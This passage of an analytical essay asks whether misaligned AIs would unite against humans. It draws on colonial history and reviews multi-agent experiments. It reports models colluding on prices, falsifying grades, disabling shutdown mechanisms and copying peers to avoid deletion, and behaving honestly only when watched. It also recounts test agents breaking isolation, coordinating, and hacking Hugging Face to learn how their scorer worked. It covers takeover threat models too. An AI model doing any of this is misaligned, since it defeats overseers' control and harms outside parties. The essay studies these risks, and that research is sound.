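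The prophet would have been badly wrong, because European states divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully even though they were constantly at war, and their laws did little for the people who lived there. Kokotajlo expects something similar from AIs, even if they have different designs, goals and owners and people explicitly tell them to compete. He sees this as part of an older pattern, in which raiders who destroyed one farming village might later face an army that thousands of farmers had spent years paying for, although farming societies also fought each other.

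*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes the same point with an invented tribe that tries to play two hostile nations off against each other and loses its land to both. When a reader disputed the history, the writer asked how often the colonized had come out ahead. The reader replied that the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably in part because of the powers they allied with. But in the 1830s, when European empires no longer competed for the region, the United States expelled most of the Cherokee from their homeland.

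### Agreements among the colonizers

The best-known partition is that of Africa, which many people date to the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. Delegates from fourteen governments attended, but no African ruler did. According to *Between law and history* (Craven, 2015), the conference's overt purpose was to manage colonization so that the rivals wouldn't go to war.

The powers divided the continent through many separate bargains over more than twenty years, rather than at the conference. The historian Sybil Crowe, whom Craven quotes, pointed out that the conference's rules for new claims covered only the coast of West Africa, nearly all of which the powers had already seized. The rules also required little more than telling the other powers about each claim. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) traced the history of all 107 borders between African territories in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*.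 By 1887, the powers had drawn a first version of 31% of them and the final version of only 7%. The median border first appeared in 1891 and took its final form in 1908.

To limit conflict over these claims, the powers agreed that whichever of them signed a recognized treaty with an African ruler would gain all of that ruler's territory. The prophet's advice would have backfired here, because a ruler who signed a treaty in the hope of protection gave one European state a claim that the others would accept.

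African rulers still had some influence, because Europeans needed them to explain where one state ended and the next began. Paine and colleagues found that older political frontiers directly affected 62% of the borders, and some Africans took part in the negotiations. Their influence helped to decide where the borders between colonies ran, but it rarely affected whether a region was colonized.

Rivals can also dispossess a third party without agreeing to do so. The conference's plan for central Africa was free trade for everyone, and its overt purpose was to prevent colonization. Craven argues that the attempt to put the plan into practice brought colonial rule.

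The colonial powers also sometimes fought on the same side. In 1900 members of China's Boxer movement, with support from the imperial court, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing. Eight powers, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Japan and the United States, sent troops that captured the city. The following year they made China agree to pay 450 million ounces (taels) of silver in compensation. Less than three years later, Russia and Japan were at war over Manchuria and Korea. A brief shared interest was enough for the powers to invade China together, but they didn't go on to partition it, partly because each feared what the others would take. *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook, lists China among the few countries that kept their independence in this period, along with Ethiopia, Persia, the Ottoman Empire, Japan and Thailand.

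### Conquest with the help of allies

The conquerors of Mexico and Peru succeeded even though they fought among themselves. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor brought a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated this force and recruited the survivors. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

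Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and the Spanish fought a civil war among themselves before they had finished conquering it. By 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, including Malacca, which he took against the orders of a rival Portuguese commander.

Kokotajlo asks why the locals didn't ally with some of the invaders against the rest. Part of his answer is that Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, while the Incas had never faced such an enemy. He thinks other factors mattered more, and suggests that the invaders were "united in the ways that mattered", but he doesn't explain what those ways were. Perhaps the Spaniards fought over which of them would rule, but none of them wanted the Aztecs or Incas to rule instead. Misaligned AIs would resemble them only if none expected to do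 better by leaving humans in charge.

Elsewhere, Kokotajlo has sketched a version of this story with AIs. In it, American and Chinese systems are both misaligned, and each persuades the people around it that the other is worse. Many people distrust their own AI but obey it out of fear. The AIs then fight one another through their human followers until one AI, or a coalition, wins. In Mexico, some people called for everyone to unite against the Spanish, but they were a minority.

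### Peoples who benefited from the rivalry

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and neither power colonized it. Its government tried much the same strategy as the invented tribe. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) describes how Siam's legation in London asked Britain for protection in 1892, offering in return to promise not to give territory to any foreign power without British approval. Britain refused, partly because it feared France's reaction, and told the French that it wouldn't interfere. In July 1893 French gunboats sailed up the river to Bangkok, and France demanded Siamese land east of the Mekong. When Siam asked for naval support, the British Foreign Office replied that Siam had caused the crisis by ignoring its advice.

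Britain threatened war only when France seemed about to take two provinces close to Bangkok. The foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, didn't want another great military power on the border of British India, and British merchants had nearly all of Siam's trade. In January 1896 the two governments agreed to keep their forces out of central Siam unless they acted together to defend its independence. In a dispatch printed in The Gazette, Lord Salisbury, by then prime minister, called this the agreement's most important provision.

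Jeshurun stresses that Britain and France settled Siam's future without consulting its government, though he thinks Siamese diplomats in Europe played a subtle and active role that British and French archives don't fully record. The agreement left both powers free to interfere in the outer regions. France obtained the two provinces in 1907. In 1909, according to *The Anglo Siamese Negotiations 1900 1909*, Siam gave Britain its rights over Kedah, Kelantan, Trengganu and Perlis, in what is now Malaysia. In return, Siam got a £4 million railway loan, and British subjects in Siam lost their exemption from Siamese law.

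Ethiopia made better use of the rivalry because it could also fight. By 1887 Menelik II, the future emperor, had imported about 25,000 modern rifles, according to an allAfrica article. He used Italian weapons to deter Italy and French commerce to counterbalance Britain. When he wanted a European engineer, he chose a Swiss one because Switzerland was neutral. On 1 March 1896 his army routed the Italians at Adwa, which a review in the London Review of Books calls the first decisive African victory over a European army.

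The powers still cooperated at Ethiopia's expense when it suited them. Italy occupied the port of Massawa in 1885 with Britain's consent, according to HistoryNet. When Italy invaded again in 1935, Ethiopia at first had almost no outside help. British forces joined the Ethiopians only after Italy declared war on Britain in 1940, according to BlackPast's *Battle of Adwa (Adowa), 1896*. The Italians lost control of the country the following year, so a war between colonial powers helped end the occupation.

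The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five and later six nations who lived between French Canada and the British colonies. In 1701 they promised France that they would stay neutral in its wars with Britain, while renewing their alliance with the British. Both empires courted them with gifts and trade for decades, because each feared that they would join the other. They lost most of this leverage when France gave up Canada in 1763. Twenty years later, British and American negotiators in Paris drew a border along the Niagara River, through Haudenosaunee country, with no Haudenosaunee present. *From borderlands to borders* (Adelman and Aron, 1999) describes this as part of a wider pattern in North America, where contested zones turned into fixed borders once the surrounding powers stopped competing for them.

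### What separated the outcomes

Siam did better than most states in its position. Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that buffer states, those between two rivals, were significantly more likely than other states to cease to exist. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Fazal's book *State Death* allows for rare exceptions when something limits the rivals' resources or their incentive to invade. These findings depend on which peoples count as states, since European governments never recognized many of the peoples they conquered. Lemke proposes new definitions of both a state and its death in *How States Die*.

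Siam's geography may explain why it was an exception. Suppose each power would gain 10 from taking half of central Siam but lose 15 from having its rival's army next door. Both do better by leaving the centre alone. If half of the outer regions is also worth 10 and taking it keeps the armies far apart, both powers will take their share. Two AIs would leave humans a similar buffer only if they had a strong reason to stay apart, and even then humans might lose everything outside it.

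Leverage that comes from rivalry also disappears when the rivalry does. The Haudenosaunee lost theirs because of a single war fought mainly between other powers. Ethiopia had its own army, so it depended less on relations among the Europeans. But its victory at Adwa kept it independent for only forty years, by which time the Italians had aircraft and poison gas.

Unity also sometimes helped societies resist conquest. Menelik assembled his army from across Ethiopia, whereas many of the Aztecs' subjects fought for Cortés. But having a single ruler could be a weakness, because Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. The Maya had no emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. A similar precaution for AI might be to avoid depending on any one system or official whose capture would give an AI control of everything else.

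### Which of the three cases the history resembles

All of humanity is in the position of the colonized only if the AIs serve themselves. If the AIs obey their owners, the owners are the colonizers and the AIs are more like their ships and soldiers.

| | Colonizers | Colonized | Closest historical episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinated** | Misaligned AIs that agree on a division | All humans | The partition of Africa |
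| **Uncoordinated** | Misaligned AIs that expand separately | All humans | The conquest of Mexico and Peru |
| **Rival-principals** | States or companies with obedient AIs | People without strong AI | The partition of Africa, or a war between empires |

In the rival-principals case, colonial history is most worrying for people in countries without advanced AI. If only the United States and China had such systems, about four-fifths of humanity would live elsewhere. Dispossessing them would be a terrible injustice, but nearly all humans would be disempowered only if most Americans and Chinese also lost their influence. The main danger to the colonizers' home countries was war. Disputes over North America, for example, helped to start the Seven Years' War between Britain and France. No war between colonial powers came close to ending humanity, so colonial history is little evidence that a war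 between aligned AIs would be existential.

Governments also created colonizers they couldn't control. European states gave chartered companies the right to trade in distant places, and often to raise armies and make treaties there. In 1784 the British Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were against the nation's wishes. The East India Company's governor-general, Richard Wellesley, nevertheless conquered large parts of India between 1798 and 1805. Letters took months to reach London, so the Company's directors could do little to stop him. But Britain kept the territory, which suggests its government may not have minded as much as the law implied. Cortés similarly disobeyed his superiors but conquered Mexico in the king's name.

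King Leopold II of Belgium is a closer parallel to a misaligned AI. As Craven recounts, his association in the Congo grew out of scientific and philanthropic work, and the powers at the Berlin conference discussed whether to trust it to keep the region open to everyone's trade. By the end of the conference, it had gained recognition as a state. Crowe notes that trade in the Congo then became highly monopolistic, and the region saw some of the worst brutalities in colonial history. Rival governments might make the same mistake by trusting a supposedly neutral AI, as they do with Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*.

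The parallel is limited because a misaligned AI that disempowered humanity would have to conquer its home country, which none of these companies or adventurers did.

### Disease, time and the choice of examples

Disease may explain some of the conquests better than strategy does. Smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo conceded that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war and whose enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, so he took less land than Cortés or Pizarro did.

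The relative numbers of colonizers and native peoples affected how long conquest lasted. In North America, settlers came to outnumber native peoples, who never regained most of their land. In India and most of Africa, Europeans remained a small minority who relied on local workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Those colonies became independent in the twentieth century, many of them after the Second World War had weakened the colonizers. Their independence makes colonial history weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control, which an existential catastrophe requires. But AIs would probably be more like the North American settlers, because they could copy themselves quickly and might not need human labour.

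AIs could also move much faster than the European powers, which took about four centuries to achieve domination. In 1800, China and the Ottoman Empire were still major powers, and Europeans controlled little of Africa beyond parts of the coast. A slow conquest gives people time to adapt, as Menelik did by buying modern rifles. Kokotajlo argues that the important period is the time before resistance becomes unrealistic, which can be much shorter than the time before the worst harm. The Aztecs, for example, had about two years. Speed could also be a disadvantage for AIs. European states had dealt with one another for centuries before they divided Africa, while AIs might have only months, although they could learn from the human record.

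The choice of examples is another problem. Kokotajlo says he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, but predicted from the other two conquests that there would be a third like them, and then found it. He also says the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, so he wasn't leaving out a long list of failures. But conquerors from the same region and period had similar weapons and learned from each other, so their three successes provide less evidence than three independent ones would. Siam and Ethiopia are hand-picked as well. Fazal's study is a better guide to how often buffer states survive, because it includes those that didn't.

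A historical case can disprove a claim that something never happens, but even a perfect set of cases couldn't give the probability that AIs will unite against humans. The partition of Africa shows that bitter rivals can divide a third party's land, and Siam shows that they don't always do so. Kokotajlo says his examples are suggestive but don't prove anything about AI.

### People build the AIs

The greatest difference from colonization is that people create the AIs. People train them, own the computers they run on, and can test, retrain or switch them off, whereas no tribe could change what the colonizers wanted. People will also have years of experience with weaker AIs, while the people of the Americas knew nothing about the society the conquistadors came from. Rival companies will also find it hard to keep a large technological lead secret.

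However, a power that starts out strong can still lose its position. The East India Company was far weaker than the Mughal Empire when it arrived in India, and it needed the emperor's permission to trade. Nearly two centuries later, Wellesley, the Company's governor-general, was offering Indian rulers protection in exchange for control of their foreign policy. Rulers who accepted had to pay for the Company's troops, and those who fell behind often had to give up land instead. The ruler of Hyderabad accepted such a treaty in 1798 because he was more afraid of his neighbours than of the Company.

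## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Since 2024, researchers have studied how AI systems treat one another by having language models set prices, share simulated fisheries, grade other models and lead fictional nuclear powers. Each study tests only a small step in one of the three arguments.

Hammond and colleagues offer a way to sort these experiments. They place price-fixing and hidden messages under collusion, and military rivalry and the overuse of shared resources under conflict. They treat selection pressures separately, as one of seven factors that can lead to any kind of failure.

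| Failure or risk factor | Closest case | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| **Collusion** | Coordinated | Setting prices, protecting other models |
| **Conflict** | Uncoordinated or rival-principals | Sharing resources, handling nuclear crises |
| **Miscoordination** | None in particular | None of those below |
| **Selection pressures** | Uncoordinated or rival-principals | Competing for customers, votes and attention |

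These experiments match the three scenarios only loosely because most of the agents follow their instructions. An agent that overfishes because a researcher told it to look after itself is aligned with that researcher. Its behaviour can show how separate actions add up to harm, but not whether training would produce AIs with hostile goals.

### Raising prices without communicating

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing firms a pricing agent based on GPT-4. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating.

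The demand formula in the experiment creates a prisoner's dilemma. If each product costs 1 to make, the profits in a single period are:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| The first undercuts at 1.66 and the second stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price earns an extra 7.5 in that period. If the rival responds by returning to the competitive price, the firm earns 11.4 less in every later period than it did before undercutting. Two firms that expect this response can keep prices high without discussing it.

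The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and each run lasted 300 periods. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets. Agents instructed to avoid anything that would undermine profitability earned total profits close to a monopolist's. Prices and profits were lower when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

The agents' notes helped explain the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset the game to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set higher prices than it had before, so concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices.

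Fish and colleagues report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2 and with firms that used different pricing algorithms. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents selling several products divided the market between them. Language models have also coordinated secretly in some laboratory tests.

These results support one premise of the coordinated case, that AIs can reach a bargain and keep it, and they suggest that this doesn't take superhuman intelligence. But the pricing agents made money for their owners at the expense of customers, whereas an AI that joined a revolt would be acting against its owner.

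The price bargain also held because either side could punish the other in the next period, a threat that would be much weaker near the end of a takeover. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AIs could collude in routine work, for example by approving one another's mistakes, than that they could stay united in a revolt.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues studied models that, unlike the pricing agents, had nothing obvious to gain from helping each other. They gave a model a record of its past dealings with another AI agent, and then a routine task such as grading that agent's work. If the model did the task honestly, the other agent would be shut down.

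All eight models sometimes protected another agent without being told to, by giving it false grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying it to a different computer. Some behaved honestly only when they believed that people were monitoring them. The models protected both cooperative and uncooperative agents, but protected the cooperative ones more. The highest rates of protection reached 99%.

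The other agent's presence also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another agent was present and in 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing tasks that would lead to a shutdown and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

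This is a problem for Drexler's proposal to have AIs look for flaws in each other's work, because a critic could pass failing work to keep another model from being shut down, without being part of a conspiracy.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested five of the same models and found the same pattern in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again, their new results didn't match their published figures either. Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

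The replication also tested whether models protect AIs more than they protect humans, which matters more for the coordinated case. In some trials, the model graded a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the researchers found no significant difference in how much the models protected humans and AIs. The coordinated case requires AIs that side with each other against people, whereas these models seemed to protect colleagues of either kind. A harder test would make a model choose between protecting a human and protecting an AI.

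It is also unclear whether more capable models would protect other agents more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to do so more than larger ones. More reasoning made the behaviour more common in Gemini 3 Flash but less common in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why models behave this way. They might be playing a role, imitating their training data or applying a rule against harm too broadly, or they might really be motivated to preserve other models. The fictional company in the experiments is called OpenBrain, as in *AI 2027*, so a model trained on that story could have learned how AIs at OpenBrain are supposed to behave.

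### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation similar to the river valley example in the uncoordinated case. In one version, five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit.

Each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over a full year. If each catches 11 tons a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month, and each agent has caught 39 tons.

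The researchers tested fifteen models, running each one five times on this game and five times on each of two similar games. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53% of its runs, and most of the smaller models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Adding a selfish newcomer lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 53% to 33%. Groups lasted longer when their instructions asked them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

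Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to poor foresight, which suggests that more capable models would do better. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”*, confirmed that large models can sustain the fishery and that small ones fail without the extra instruction, though they ran each of the original setups only three times. They also put different models in the same group and found that strong ones could lead weaker ones to fish more carefully.

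Newer models still failed in a harder game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in a game where four copies of the same model shared a reserve of electricity that refilled over time. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity supply going, and the agents couldn't communicate.

All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could refill fast enough to meet total demand. When demand was 20% above the reserve's maximum refill rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate. Within five to seven rounds, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the agents' own supply later fell.

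The agents could have avoided this by cutting some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even completely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to the future. The agents therefore behaved as if they cared too little about later rounds, and selfishness alone doesn't explain their failure.

The electricity agents took too much even though, unlike the factories in the river valley, they suffered from the shortage themselves. But they had no way to negotiate, and there was no person watching the reserve who could step in.

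### Letting the agents make laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the fishing agents govern themselves by proposing laws, written as short computer programs, and passing them by majority vote. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish per round and left the game permanently if it ran out. Eight models played each version five times.

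When fish were plentiful, 75% of the groups with laws lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without. This difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. When the lake could not feed all five agents, only 2.5% of the groups with laws and none of those without succeeded.

Two changes each raised the success rate in the shortage to 27.5%, or eleven of forty runs. One was a shared treasury that started with 100 units, and ten of its eleven successes kept all five agents. The other was letting the models reason at greater length, but all eleven of those successes involved removing at least one agent from the group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where members of a group decide how much to contribute to something they all share.

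Rehm's agents were also less protective of each other than the models in the shutdown experiments. In seven of the eight models, agents were more willing to approve their own proposals to remove another agent than their own proposals to remove themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its proposals 85% of the time when they named another agent and 3% of the time when they named itself. A model that protects another when it isn't at risk itself may not do so when its own survival is at stake, as it would be for many members of a risky revolt.

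### Leading countries in a crisis

The rival-principals case depends on how AIs would behave when they advise or command opposing states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each lead an imaginary country for fourteen simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started each game with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated at times, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

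In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give in.

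Payne also compared games with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained without a deadline but much more aggressive with one. This fits bargaining theory, since an opponent has less chance to retaliate near the end of a game. The rate of nuclear use therefore depends partly on how the experimenter designs the game.

These results are a reason not to put current models in command of nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about whether governments with aligned AIs would go to war. The models acted as leaders, whereas a leader could reject the advice of an aligned AI adviser. Neither study had humans play the same games for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the scenario.

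In a more direct test, each model would advise a separate principal with known preferences, in a dispute where at least one settlement would be better for both sides than war. Researchers could vary whether inspections were possible and whether promises were binding, and see whether the models found a settlement. This would test Fearon's explanations for war as well as the models' caution.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

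Competition could also make the AIs themselves worse. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had language models compete to write the most persuasive sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the texts that a simulated audience preferred, and compared each model before and after this training.

| Competition | Gain from training | Change in harmful content |
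|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These are the paper's headline figures. Deception increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. This supports the point, made in reply to the breeder's objection, that people can select only for traits they can observe, because the audience chose the messages it liked without a reliable way to tell which were true.

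The last figure, 188.6%, is a relative increase, so the change may be less dramatic than it sounds. Misleading posts could have gone from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 100, or from 20 in 100 to about 58. Language models played the audience, whereas real customers can return a bad product, warn their friends or sue. A company that expected this would have a reason to train its model differently.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied selection among users instead of training. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude for three games. Then 512 simulated users played these strategies against one another and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more.

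In one of the games, each player has 1 unit of money and can keep it or contribute it to a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone. If all contribute, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. In a group of four, a player gets back 0.5 of its own contribution, so it gains 0.5 by keeping the money. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03, so it gains about 0.97 by keeping the money.

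In larger groups, most of the population ended up using selfish strategies, and everyone did poorly. Each assistant had done what its user asked, and the users had sensibly copied their more successful neighbours. The boards in the production web faced the same problem.

But the players were anonymous and could not negotiate, so they could not reward or punish a particular player. Real companies can often see which competitor has broken an agreement, and governments can fine that competitor. Willis and colleagues also say their results show the direction of selection pressure but do not predict how quickly any real population would change.

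### Sensitivity to wording

The clearest finding common to the experiments is that small changes in wording can have large effects. Fish and colleagues got much higher prices by changing a few lines of the instructions. In one of Rehm's tests, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. In another, the same removal passed 8% of the time when the voters saw at once who would have to go, and 55% of the time when the removal was to happen later.

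Earlier experiments on self-preservation had the same weakness. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced much of the scheming in those studies to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, the risk fell almost to zero. Song says her team's prompts did not include such language.

A figure such as 95% or 99% therefore describes a model in one situation and may not apply in others. This is partly good news, because a developer that finds a dangerous prompt can change it. But with many AI systems, no single developer writes all the prompts, and a pricing agent's owner may be happy with a dangerous prompt that raises profits.

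The experiments also show that a group can do harm even if every member follows its instructions. This happened with the pricing agents, the electricity agents and the users who copied one another. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the harm.

The experiments gave mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. Larger models managed the fishery better, and larger Qwen models protected other agents less. But GPT-5.2 still raised prices, and more reasoning made some models more selfish. Most of the 2026 studies of shared resources and selection used small or inexpensive models, partly because large groups cost a lot to run.

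### Role-play and short games

None of the models faced real stakes. A model that treats a nuclear crisis as fiction may escalate because that is what happens in thrillers. A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better than it otherwise would. Potter and colleagues tried to make their scenarios more realistic by running some of them with software that companies use to build agents. According to Kahn, Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the other model in those runs too. The agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident took real, unauthorized actions to help each other, so fictional scenarios can't fully explain this behavior.

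The games are also short. Twelve rounds of fishing leave agents little time to build a reputation or repair a bad rule, so the games may make cooperation look harder than it is. They can't show people slowly coming to depend on AI, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Nearly all of the games contain only AIs, so no human can switch off an agent, change its instructions or offer it a better deal.

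That last omission matters most for the coordinated case, which depends on AIs preferring an alliance with each other to an offer from humans. Researchers could test this preference by giving two models different goals and letting each negotiate with both a human and the other model. They could vary how generous the human's offer is and how well each side can guarantee its promises. If the models usually chose whoever made the more reliable offer, keeping promises to AIs would be a practical way to keep them from allying with each other.

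## Incidents involving many automated systems

Automated systems owned by competing firms affected one another in real markets long before language models could work as agents. In July 2026, AI agents cooperated against the wishes of the company running them. Unlike the experiments, these incidents had real consequences, but nobody designed them to test a theory, and none fits neatly into one of the three cases.

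### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and then mostly recovered. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. That September the two main American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report that traced the start of the crash to a program one investment firm was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of share prices) worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price.

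High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one span of 14 seconds, the high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other traders' systems paused because prices were moving so quickly, which left fewer buyers. The futures exchange then automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. American prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on a British trader who had placed fake orders.

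The crash resembles the cascade in the uncoordinated case, because each program made conditions worse for the others without any agreement. But the programs were following their owners' instructions, so the crash did not require misaligned AI. A pause of a few seconds was enough to stop it because one exchange could halt all trading in the contract, but no comparable mechanism exists for a whole economy.

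### Petrol prices in Germany

Many German petrol stations began using pricing software around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as a change in how often it adjusted them.

Adopting the software raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by about 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about 2 cents. The increase began roughly a year after both stations adopted it, as one would expect if the programs slowly learned that undercutting a rival starts a price war.

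The study is a real-world counterpart to the laboratory experiments in which language models kept prices high. But it doesn't show what the programs had learned, and stations that rented the same software might have set similar prices for other reasons. The programs may have stopped competing without any agreement among humans, but they were serving their owners, like the pricing agents in those experiments.

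### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers and copied private data.

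*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought. The investigators, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report.

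The trouble began when agents got stuck on impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the intended flaw is no help in 30–40% of its programs. Within hours, the agents could work out the right answer to any task without doing it, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

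Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining passwords or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could find | 44 |
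| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. According to the later classification, this was the main aim of only about 30% of them, while about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

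### How the agents organized themselves

One agent with a large computing budget took charge of much of the early work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Agents used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with one another, though this didn't always work. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

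Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the other agents. One was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, so another told it that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead. Many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments dropped its own attempt when it decided the risk to its task was too high. Still, Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents exploiting the others' work without contributing.

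The agents' willingness to help may have come from their training. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate this. If training was the cause, developers could change it, but they also have a commercial reason to build agents that work well in teams.

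### One system or many?

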